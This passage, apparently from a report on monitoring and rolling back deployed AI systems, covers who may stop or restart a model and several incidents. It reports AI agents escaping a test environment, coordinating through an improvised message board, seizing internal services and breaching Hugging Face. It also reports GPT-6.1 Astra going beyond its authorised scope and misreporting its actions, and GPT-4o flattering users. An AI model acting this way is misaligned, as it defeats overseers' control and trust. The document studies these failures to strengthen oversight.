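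Other articles of the Act contain the duty to intervene. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them, for instance with a stop button. Article 26 requires deployers to give those people the necessary authority. The EU has postponed all three articles until December 2027 or later.

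Sidhu and colleagues define incident monitoring in terms of data that makes it possible to detect incidents and understand their causes. They count the first sorting of alerts as part of detection, including assigning the severity level that routes each alert to a responder. Their definition therefore includes steps that lead up to a decision, but not the decision itself.

None of the three definitions of monitoring requires the power to intervene. The case for adding this requirement comes from decision theory, where information that can't change any decision has no value.

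### What a warning is worth

Information is worth the amount by which it lowers the expected cost of the best available choice. Suppose the company releases a larger update than usual, with a 4% chance of a fault instead of 2%. As before, leaving a faulty update running costs 20 and rolling it back costs 1. Without monitoring, the company does best to leave the update running, because the expected cost is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, while rolling back every such update would cost 1.

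Now add a perfect monitor, which shows at once whether the update is faulty. If the person watching may roll it back, the company pays 1 in the 4% of cases with a fault and nothing in the others, so the expected cost falls to 0.04:

*value of information = 0.8 − 0.04 = 0.76*

If nobody is allowed to roll back the update, the company still pays 20 in 4% of cases. The expected cost stays at 0.8 even with a perfect monitor, so the monitor is worth nothing.

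Most companies are somewhere between these extremes. If the watcher has to persuade a manager, and half the harm happens before the manager agrees, a fault costs 10 in harm plus 1 for the rollback:

| Monitor | Who may roll back | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone | 0.80 |
| Perfect | Nobody | 0.80 |
| Perfect | A manager, after half the harm | 0.44 |
| Daily flag count with a limit of 5,395 | The engineer, at once | 0.06 |
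| Perfect | The engineer, at once | 0.04 |

The fourth row uses the earlier estimate that this limit catches the fault 97% of the time, and it assumes that a fault missed on the first day is never caught. An ordinary monitor whose warnings go to someone who can act on them is worth about twice as much as a perfect monitor whose warnings wait for a manager. A company that already has a reasonable monitor may therefore gain more from rewriting its rules on who decides than from a better classifier.

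An indicator is useless, even to an engineer with full authority to stop the system, if its readings can't change the decision. One that could never raise the estimated probability of a fault to the 5% threshold would lead to the same decision every time.

A dashboard can also do harm if the people watching it can't stop the system, because managers may approve riskier updates knowing that somebody is watching. If this raises the chance of a fault from 4% to 6%, the expected loss rises from 0.8 to 1.2.

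### Uses of a dashboard that nobody can act on

A dashboard can still be useful when nobody may stop the live system, because its readings help engineers improve the next version. Rao and colleagues give this as one reason for measuring deployed systems. Suppose the record of one fault leads to a new test that halves the chance of a fault in the next large update, from 4% to 2%. That saves 0.4, all of it for future users. The value-of-information argument still seems to apply, but to a later decision: the record has value only if someone is free to change or delay the next release. A live dashboard also seems an expensive way to get this benefit, since engineers could learn as much from a log they read a month later.

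People outside the company can also act on the readings. A clinic may stop using the assistant, a researcher may publish a warning, and a regulator may intervene. A dashboard alone can support these decisions, but only if the people making them can see the readings. If only employees can open the dashboard, a clinic can't use the readings until the company shares them.

Deterrence fits the reply less well. A product team that knows clinicians will count its dangerous answers may test more carefully before release. If that lowers the chance of a fault from 4% to 3%, the expected cost falls to 0.6, even though nobody can roll anything back. In this case, the team being monitored changed its own decision before the reading. The effect probably still depends on someone's power to impose a consequence later, such as refusing the team's next release, because a team that has seen several bad readings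 pass without consequence has little reason to fear another.

Accountability is the use that the reply cannot fully explain. Some of its value lies in later decisions, as when a board dismisses an executive because of what the dashboard showed and who had seen it. But the parents of a child who received a wrong dose may be owed an explanation even if it changes nobody's decision. The calculation gives that explanation no value because it includes only costs that some choice could alter. Anyone who thinks people are owed the truth for its own sake will see this as a defect in the calculation.

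These are good reasons to keep measuring, but none of them helps a user who asks about a dose at 03:00. The company can deal with this practical problem without settling what "monitoring" means. It can add a seventh entry to each line of the risk register, naming the decision the indicator can trigger and the person who may make it. If the entry is blank, the company should call the indicator research or record-keeping, because a clinic that reads in its contract that the company "monitors" medical advice will probably assume that someone can stop it.

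### Assigning the right to stop

Five people or bodies could have the authority to stop the assistant, and each has a different weakness. The on-call engineer is awake and knows the commands but can't judge whether a dose is safe. The product owner, who is responsible for the assistant's features and revenue, knows what users would lose in a rollback but also has the most to lose personally. The head of medical safety understands the harm but may be asleep. The chief executive can weigh all of these concerns but takes hours to reach and brief, and the board meets only a few times a year.

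One workable principle is to match the right to the cost of the action. Withdrawing an update is justified at a probability of 5%, but if shutting down the whole assistant costs 10, the same loss of 20 would justify it only at 50%. The cheap action needs little evidence, so the company can leave it to whoever is on duty. The expensive one calls for more evidence and a broader view. The company might write:

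| Who | May do alone | Needs someone else's agreement to |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Withdraw the latest update; stop answers about doses | Restart anything |
| Product owner | The same | Restart anything |
| Head of medical safety | Restrict any medical answers for as long as necessary | Shut down the whole assistant |
| Chief executive | Shut down the whole assistant | Restart medical answers |
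| Board | Set these rules; order a stop that the chief executive has refused | Take part in a live incident |

Every right to stop the system also needs a deputy who is on duty when its holder isn't. Otherwise, nobody can use that right at 02:00 if its only holder is asleep.

People must also be able to use their right to stop the system without damaging their careers. Because most withdrawals near the 5% threshold remove a sound update, an engineer who follows the rule will often look wrong. Judging engineers by how many of their withdrawals proved necessary would teach them to wait for near certainty, regardless of the written threshold. It is fairer to judge them by whether the reading had crossed the limit when they acted.

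### Many people to stop, few to restart

Companies often hear that they should let many people stop a system but only a few restart it. The usual example is Toyota's factories, where any assembly worker can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody solves the problem in time.

The first half of this advice has a hidden cost. When any one of several people can stop a system, the most nervous of them decides. Suppose each person fails to recognise 10% of faulty updates and judges independently of the others. With a 4% chance of a fault, the expected cost depends on how often each person would stop a sound update by mistake:

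| Sound updates that each person would wrongly stop | One person may stop | Any of five may stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.09 |

If five careless people could each stop an update, together they would stop about 41% of sound ones, and the company would do better to give only one of them that right. Five careful people are better than one because a fault would have to get past all of them. A broad right to stop therefore works best with a shared threshold, so that people act on a reading over the limit or a confirmed dangerous answer rather than general unease. The case for a broad right also gets stronger as stopping becomes less disruptive.

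The arithmetic supports limiting who may restart the system much more clearly than limiting who may stop it. Suppose the update is still faulty after a repair, and each person independently has a 10% chance of wrongly believing it is fixed. The chance that somebody restarts it is 41% if any one of five people may do so, but 1% if two named people must agree. Two engineers who read the same dashboard don't judge independently, so the company would do better to require the engineer to show that the repair works and the clinician to check a fresh sample of answers.

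### Automatic stops

An automatic stop can act at night without waiting for permission, because someone authorised it in advance. OpenAI lists monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity among the safeguards for Astra, its most capable family of models in 2026. Automatic stops particularly suit AI agents, which can do a lot of damage in the minutes a person takes to respond.

The trigger has to be hard to set off by mistake or on purpose. On an average day the assistant's count is only 217 flags short of breaking the limit of 5,395. If breaking the limit automatically withdrew the latest update, anyone could force a rollback by sending 217 harmless questions that the classifier tends to flag. A news story about a painkiller could also force one by prompting similar questions. The default action in the company's severity table is safer because it withdraws the update only if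 people don't find an innocent explanation within two hours.

Stopping the system can also be dangerous. If a hospital relies on an AI tool to put urgent scans first, switching it off at 02:00 may leave a bleeding patient at the bottom of the list. An automatic stop is suitable only where users have something safe to fall back on.

### What the leading developers' frameworks say

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety and security frameworks of 11 AI developers. About half indicated a dedicated framework for responding to incidents and investigating them. Their summaries of seven of the companies include these arrangements:

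| Company | Who has a stated role | What the framework provides for |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Security operations centres, day and night | Protocols for escalating and responding to reported AI incidents |
| Anthropic | A Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer answers for interim measures if a model's capabilities exceed safety thresholds |
| G42 | A Frontier AI Governance Board | The board develops a plan for responding to breaches of the framework |
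| Google DeepMind | Nobody named | Monitoring and response after release; possible extra monitoring if a model could undermine human control |
| Magic | Nobody named | Delaying or pausing development if risks pass a threshold |
| Microsoft | Product teams | Teams must triage and address problems after release; crisis managers support the response |
| OpenAI | Nobody named | An incident response plan, without operational details |

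None of the 11 summaries describes any employee as having the right to restrict a released model without someone else's approval. Several frameworks specify what the company will do when a model becomes too capable, which is mostly a decision about development or release, but they are much vaguer about a model that is already serving millions of people and starts to behave badly. Employees at Anthropic and xAI can report concerns anonymously, but this does not give them the right to stop a model.

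Sidhu and colleagues caution that public frameworks don't show all of a company's internal practice, so a company may have clear rules that it hasn't published. At OpenAI, however, the gap was partly internal. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a security incident listed "clarify decision rights" among the company's remedies, covering decisions such as pausing activity, isolating systems and approving their restoration.

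The same report describes two bodies above the responders. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight. Both roles suit decisions that take days and don't help a responder at night unless leaders have delegated the decision beforehand.

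The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A company could meet such a requirement without having anyone on duty who is authorized to use these controls.

### What deployers can halt themselves

A clinic that uses the assistant can't withdraw the faulty update, because the model runs on the provider's servers. It can stop its staff from using the assistant, switch off the feature that drafts replies to patients, or require a nurse to approve every answer. It can return to an earlier version only if the provider still offers one. A clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can decide for itself when to change versions.

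Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. This links monitoring to stopping more directly for deployers than the Act's definition of post-market monitoring does for providers. Like the rest of Article 26, these duties have been postponed, and they probably wouldn't apply to the general assistant.

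Deployers have the right to stop using the system but usually have too little data to know when they should. If the clinic's staff hold 200 conversations a day with the assistant, they would get a dangerous answer about once every 25 days normally and once every 8 days after the faulty update. The clinic would need months to detect that change from counts. It can, however, suspend use after a single grave answer and ask the provider whether other customers have seen the same thing. The provider could help by sending its action-level alerts to deployers and its own engineers at the same time. A clinic may have good reason to stop sooner than the provider, since its patients are more vulnerable than the average user and its nurses can answer them instead.

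### OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of warnings failing to stop an AI system comes from OpenAI. It occurred during internal testing in 2026, not in a released product, and OpenAI says it did not affect customers' data or its products. The case is still relevant to post-market monitoring because the response followed the same steps, from signal to responder to decision.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with the safeguards of its public products switched off. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. AI agents running on the models left their isolated test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data. OpenAI's staff and tools had noticed warning signs well before that:

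| Date | What people or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the response in early July were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
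| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The people who received it correctly worked out that agents were using an internal service both as a message board and as a route into the network. But they had no reason to treat this as serious, and the team that had seen similar behaviour in May could have given them one. OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised" against a stop, but that wording does not make clear who would have decided if they had advised one.

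Stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough. OpenAI acted firmly on 5 July, taking the service offline and revoking the agents' credentials, but agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, within a day of the restart. By then two groups of employees had found the message board, but the leaders of the response didn't know it existed or understand what it meant. They had repaired the weaknesses they knew about. The case supports limiting the right to restart a system at least as strongly as it supports a broad right to stop one. A rule that required someone to explain the agents' behaviour before tests resumed would have created another chance for the May observations to come to light.

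The decision was also slow on 19 July, when the response finally succeeded. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The stop then took place in stages. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version from the family on 29 July. A company with the right to stop a system may still not know everywhere it is running. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent.

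OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for the public, says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

As a remedy, OpenAI has connected its monitors, which read models' written reasoning as well as their actions, to a system that notifies security and research staff. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff are allowed to end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI was still working on a system that would end the test automatically if nobody answered the page.

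Under the pause rule, a test should now stop unless responders can show that it is safe, whereas on 27 June the test continued because they saw no need to stop it. This makes sense for internal tests, where a pause delays research but doesn't interrupt a customer's service. For a live assistant, the same rule would stop sound updates more often and do more harm. The rule also relies on staff following it under pressure, which is why the unfinished automatic stop matters.

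OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to catch these kinds of behaviour after the incident, so testing them on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. The claim is also about detection, which had worked in June.

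### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI did hold back a model because of how it behaved. The company said it would not go ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

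*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and the other whether it reported its own actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model tended to go beyond its task without checking back for directions.

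OpenAI had treated dangerous capability differently. In early August it said it could not rule out that the upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the Critical level and says the company had significantly strengthened its protections. Safeguards around a model can limit what users do with a dangerous capability. They protect less well against a model that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did, because users and overseers rely partly on the model's own reports.

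The decision shows that a judgement about conduct can block a release, but the standard it set was relative. GPT-6.1 Astra failed in comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on the same day as OpenAI's announcement, which found that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. If each model only has to match the last one, releasing a bad model makes it easier for the next bad model to pass.

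Holding back a model is also easier than withdrawing one. Release requires someone's approval, so delay or disagreement keeps an unreleased model from users but leaves a released one running. No user had built their work around GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas a rollback takes away something people already use, as OpenAI found when it reversed a GPT-4o update in 2025.

### Who should hold the decision

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. A company gains from having the best model on the market, and a competitor might use the delay to get ahead. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson therefore wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

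This pressure affects live systems too. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI pausing some work on its models while Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to carry on. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. They may have chosen differently because they had different evidence about their models, but outsiders had little way to tell.

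Jackson notes that investors had begun to react badly to news about model safety, so holding back a troublesome model may protect a company's value. The September decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if stopping were plainly bad for business. Rolling back a popular product during a dispute with a competitor would be a harder test.

Outside control also cannot fully resolve conflicts of interest. A regulator could review a release over several weeks, but the faulty update needs a decision within hours, and only the company has the readings and can issue the commands. The company therefore has to separate the conflicting interests internally for such decisions. The head of medical safety should not report to the product owner or receive a bonus for growth, and the board should hear directly about every stop that an executive overrules.

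Safety officers are biased too. One who answers for injuries but not for lost features might count only a tenth of the cost of a rollback, which would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.5%. At that threshold, 199 of every 200 borderline withdrawals would remove a sound update, and colleagues would soon look for ways around the officer. The company can protect itself from both biases by agreeing on the costs and the threshold before the release, so that neither the product owner nor the safety officer has to argue about them at 02:00.

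## Restriction and rollback

At 02:00 the on-call engineer may withdraw the latest update or stop the assistant from answering questions about doses. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of other ways companies can restrict a model, in five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. The paper is about catastrophic risks, but the same options work for lesser harms. A developer can also combine them, for instance by closing a model to the public while keeping it open to an approved list of emergency services and energy companies.

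### Interventions from mild to severe

The main options for the assistant might look like this, with approximate times. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

| Intervention | Time to take effect | Side effects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | May alter answers on unrelated subjects | Restore the old text |
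| Tighten a filter | Minutes to hours | Blocks harmless answers too | Restore the old limit |
| Disable a tool | Minutes | Tasks that need the tool fail, or the model guesses | Reconnect the tool after a test |
| Limit users or volume | Minutes | Shuts out people who did nothing wrong | Raise the limits in steps |
| Revert to an earlier version | Half an hour to a day or more | Users lose the update's improvements, and old faults return | Release a repaired version |
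| Suspend the service | Minutes | Everyone loses it, including people who rely on it | Restart in stages |
| Withdraw it for good | Minutes to switch off, months to move customers | Customers must find a replacement | Release it again, unless the company has deleted it |

A milder measure can be slower than a drastic one. Switching the whole assistant off takes minutes, while moving a million conversations a day back to an earlier version can take much longer. A company will therefore often apply a quick restriction first and prepare the rollback while that restriction is in place.

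Tightening a filter can work well as a stopgap. If the classifier can check each answer before the user sees it, the company can block every answer it flags. With the faulty update still running, this would stop 540 of the 600 dangerous conversations a day. The remaining 60 are fewer than the 200 that get through on a normal day, so for a few hours the filter would protect users better than a rollback. But it would also block about 5,000 harmless answers a day, and some of the users affected will have an urgent question about a medicine.

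Limiting volume is cruder. Halving the number of conversations halves the total harm, but each remaining user faces the same risk. Volume limits make more sense when a few accounts cause most of the trouble. If a tool is at fault, disabling it is more precise. For example, if the assistant had been reading doses from a corrupted drug database, disconnecting the database would remove that source of error, but the model might then answer from memory and do worse.

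The effects of a prompt change are the hardest to predict. An instruction never to discuss doses might stop the assistant from telling a parent that a dose is too high. The company should test even a one-line change on a few hundred stored conversations before relying on it.

### What has to go back together

A rollback restores the old behaviour only if it restores everything that produced it. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an agent's behaviour can change while its model stays the same, because it also depends on prompts, memory, tools, workflows and permissions. For the assistant, seven parts matter:

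| Part | What can go wrong if it stays at the new version |
|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned numbers) | The fault itself may remain |
| System prompt | Instructions written to correct the new model's habits distort the old one's answers |
| Tools | The old model calls a tool in a format that no longer works |
| Retrieval data (documents the assistant looks up) | The old search method can't find documents that the company has rearranged |
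| Filters | Limits tuned to the new model's wording miss the old model's errors |
| Serving code | Requests go to the wrong servers, as in one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs |
| Settings | The old model gets too little time to reason |

If each of the seven parts has an old and a new version, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the company has probably tested only two of them. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, so changing a prompt, model or tool means retesting the parts it affects. A partial rollback therefore creates a new combination during an emergency instead of returning users to one with a track record, as a complete rollback would.

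The simplest protection is to give every tested combination a single release number and store that number with each conversation. Engineers can then restore a release with one command and see which release gave a particular answer.

A rollback shouldn't revert every part of the system. If the company added a new warning about a drug to its retrieval data last night, restoring last week's data would remove the warning. Reverting a security fix would likewise reopen the hole. The company should decide beforehand which parts always stay current, and regularly test the older release with them.

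### Carrying out a rollback and checking it

For the faulty update, the engineer might follow these steps:

1. Pause all other releases, including automatic ones that could put the faulty version back.
2. Stop answers about doses while the rollback is under way.
3. Choose the last release that clinicians have checked, which may not be the most recent one.
4. Confirm that this release can still read users' current data and call the current tools.
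5. Move a small share of traffic to it, look for errors, and then move the rest.
6. Verify that the danger has fallen, and lift the restriction.
7. Tell clinics and other deployers which release they are now using.

The worked example assumes that withdrawing the update takes half an hour, during which about 8 extra dangerous conversations occur. If traffic instead moved back evenly over 24 hours, and the restriction in step 2 were not in place, there would be about 200. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that delay can make an otherwise valid intervention ineffective. Keeping the old release running on spare servers for a few weeks costs money but makes a quick return much more likely.

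To verify a rollback, engineers first check that no new conversation carries the withdrawn release's number, on the company's own site or on any partner's platform. They can then replay the conversations that clinicians confirmed as dangerous, running each one several times because answers vary.

These checks don't show whether ordinary users are safe again, so clinicians should also review fresh flags. With everyone back on the old release, 200 flags arrive in about an hour. Clinicians would confirm about 7 of these as dangerous conversations if the release were sound, and about 20 if the fault were still present. If they confirm 12 or fewer, the rollback has probably worked, since the faulty release would give such a low number only about 4% of the time. A full day's flag count is stronger evidence, because the chance of it falling below 5,358 (halfway between the normal and faulty levels)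 would be less than 1% if the fault were still present.

A restriction still in force can make this check unreliable. While the assistant refuses all questions about doses, dangerous answers become rare whichever release is running. The company therefore has to lift the restriction for a small group first and read that group's conversations. Complaints are a poor guide at this stage because people may still be reporting last week's answers.

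### What a staged rollout buys

Many companies release an update to a small share of users first and widen it in steps. This doesn't reduce the harm done before detection, at least for a fault that the company finds by counting. With a limit of three standard deviations, the company needs about 364,000 conversations for an even chance of detecting the faulty update, and each conversation adds 0.0004 dangerous ones on average:

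*364,000 × 0.0004 ≈ 146*

The number is the same at 5% of traffic as at 100%, because the test needs the same sample. The gain comes during the response. If the company takes 48 hours to act after the alarm, the totals are very different:

| | 5% of traffic | All traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the fault | 7.3 days | 8.7 hours |
| Extra dangerous conversations before detection | 146 | 146 |
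| Extra dangerous conversations during a 48-hour response | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 186 | 946 |

A staged rollout therefore mostly protects against a slow response. If the company meets the level 2 deadlines and restores a sound version within two and a half hours of the alert, 2 extra dangerous conversations occur during the response at 5% of traffic and 42 at full traffic, so staging would prevent only 40.

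Limiting an update to 5% of traffic helps more when the fault is severe. If an update added ten times as much danger, detecting it would take about 3,600 conversations, and only about 15 extra dangerous conversations would occur in that time. But if the response then took 48 hours, another 8,000 would occur at full traffic, compared with 400 at 5%.

The stages also have to be long enough to catch a fault. If the company gives the original faulty update to 5% of users for one day, to 25% for another day, and then to everyone, it has only 300,000 conversations on the new version after two days. It reaches 364,000 about an hour and a half after the update goes to all users, so the company responds at full traffic and gains almost nothing from the staging. A single day at 5% would give an even chance of catching a fault only if the fault were much bigger, raising dangerous advice from 2 to about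 13 in 10,000 conversations.

Most updates are sound and some make the assistant safer, so long stages can also do harm by delaying them. If 1 update in 50 is faulty in this way, as assumed earlier, a week at 5% with a 48-hour response prevents an average of about 15 dangerous conversations per release. If the typical sound update prevented just 3 dangerous conversations a day, keeping it from 95% of users for that week would allow about 20. A company should therefore roll out an urgent safety repair faster than a new feature.

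Someone must also be able to reverse a deployment stage. Carlucci and colleagues examined developers' published safety frameworks and found a named person who could expand a model's internal deployment, but no one named who could reduce it.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known rollback of a chatbot involved ChatGPT. OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

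The update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model for good answers during training. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

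The tests before release gave little warning. The new version generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the version because of the good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

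The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval tends to score well on approval, whether or not its advice is good. A larger trial with the same measure would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer without correcting this bias.

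OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

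The prompt change was a sensible first step, since the rollback would take another day. The rollout gave little protection because it reached everyone within about two days, before staff had recognised the fault, so they had to investigate and respond at full traffic. OpenAI also hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users who noticed a change in ChatGPT's manner were less likely to connect it with a release.

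OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even subtle changes. Its 2026 decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's conduct is consistent with the first promise. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the update was or how much the prompt change alone reduced the problem.

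### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

OpenAI could cure its problem by restoring an older model. That would have achieved nothing for the 2026 faults in Claude Code, which Anthropic traced to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Duration | Purpose | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days | Shorter waits | Anthropic reversed it |
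| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days | Faster, cheaper return to old sessions | Anthropic repaired a bug |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | 4 days | Less wordy answers | Anthropic removed it |

The first change lowered the default effort level from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in the program, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. After more complaints, it restored the higher default.

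The second change was supposed to clear an idle session's old reasoning only once, but a bug cleared it at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the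 related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The third change added a prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

The faults were hard to separate because they overlapped. The first two were both live from 26 March to 7 April but affected different sessions. One reduced effort for anyone who kept the default, while the other appeared only after a long break. Together, the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The second fault remained for three days after Anthropic reversed the first change, so anyone judging by complaints could have concluded that the reversal had failed.

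The third fault, a brevity instruction, began six days after the repair of the second, on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7. It affected Opus 4.7 and the two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose users had already been exposed to the first two faults. Because of the timing, a user whose code suddenly got worse might well have blamed the new model.

Anthropic could rule out the weights because the same models worked normally when customers used them through its API, the interface for other companies' software, instead of through Claude Code. The systems that run the models were also unaffected. If a company has more than one product built on the same model and only one gets worse, engineers should look first at that product's prompt, settings and code.

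Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the Claude Code prompt, and to have more staff use the exact public version. Changes that might make the model less capable will also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", a wait during which problems can emerge. Staggering the start dates of changes would also help, because overlapping rollouts can recreate the same confusion.

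Anthropic lost some goodwill because it responded slowly. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong, and that some users cancelled their subscriptions. The head of one security firm said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The firm's figure combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, while Anthropic's 3% came from one evaluation of the brevity instruction alone, so the two aren't comparable.

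### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback protects later users but doesn't help people who have already received a wrong dose. In the original 32-hour example, the assistant gives dangerous advice in about 800 conversations, including about 267 that would have occurred anyway. The classifier flags about 720 of these conversations and raises roughly 7,400 flags in total. Reading every flag at three minutes each would take about 370 hours, and the company would still miss the 80 or so people whose conversations weren't flagged. It could first review questions about children and those involving the largest doses, and show a general warning in the assistant to everyone who had asked about medicines.

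Agents create a further problem because they act as well as advise. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rolling back an agent as returning it to an earlier checkpoint and taking compensating actions, where they exist, for anything it has already done. If a clinic lets the assistant send prescription requests to pharmacies, for example, restoring last week's release won't cancel requests that have already gone out. Staff would have to list every request that the faulty release sent, cancel the wrong ones and find out which patients had already collected their medicine.

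Compensating actions can also do damage. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives the example of restoring a private file from a saved copy, which may erase a colleague's later work. People may still remember a public message after its author has deleted it. The paper sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, and its default gate requires confirmation before any action in the upper three. Checking an action beforehand works better than rolling it back afterwards, although frequent approval requests may cause the same fatigue as frequent alerts.

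Stored memory can carry a fault back into the restored release. Suppose the faulty assistant saved a note that a user's son takes 10 ml of a syrup when the right dose is 5 ml. The older release will read the note and may repeat the error. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It finds that research concentrates on storing and retrieving information, with less on governing or recovering it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". OpenAI saw cases in which users' stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was widespread.

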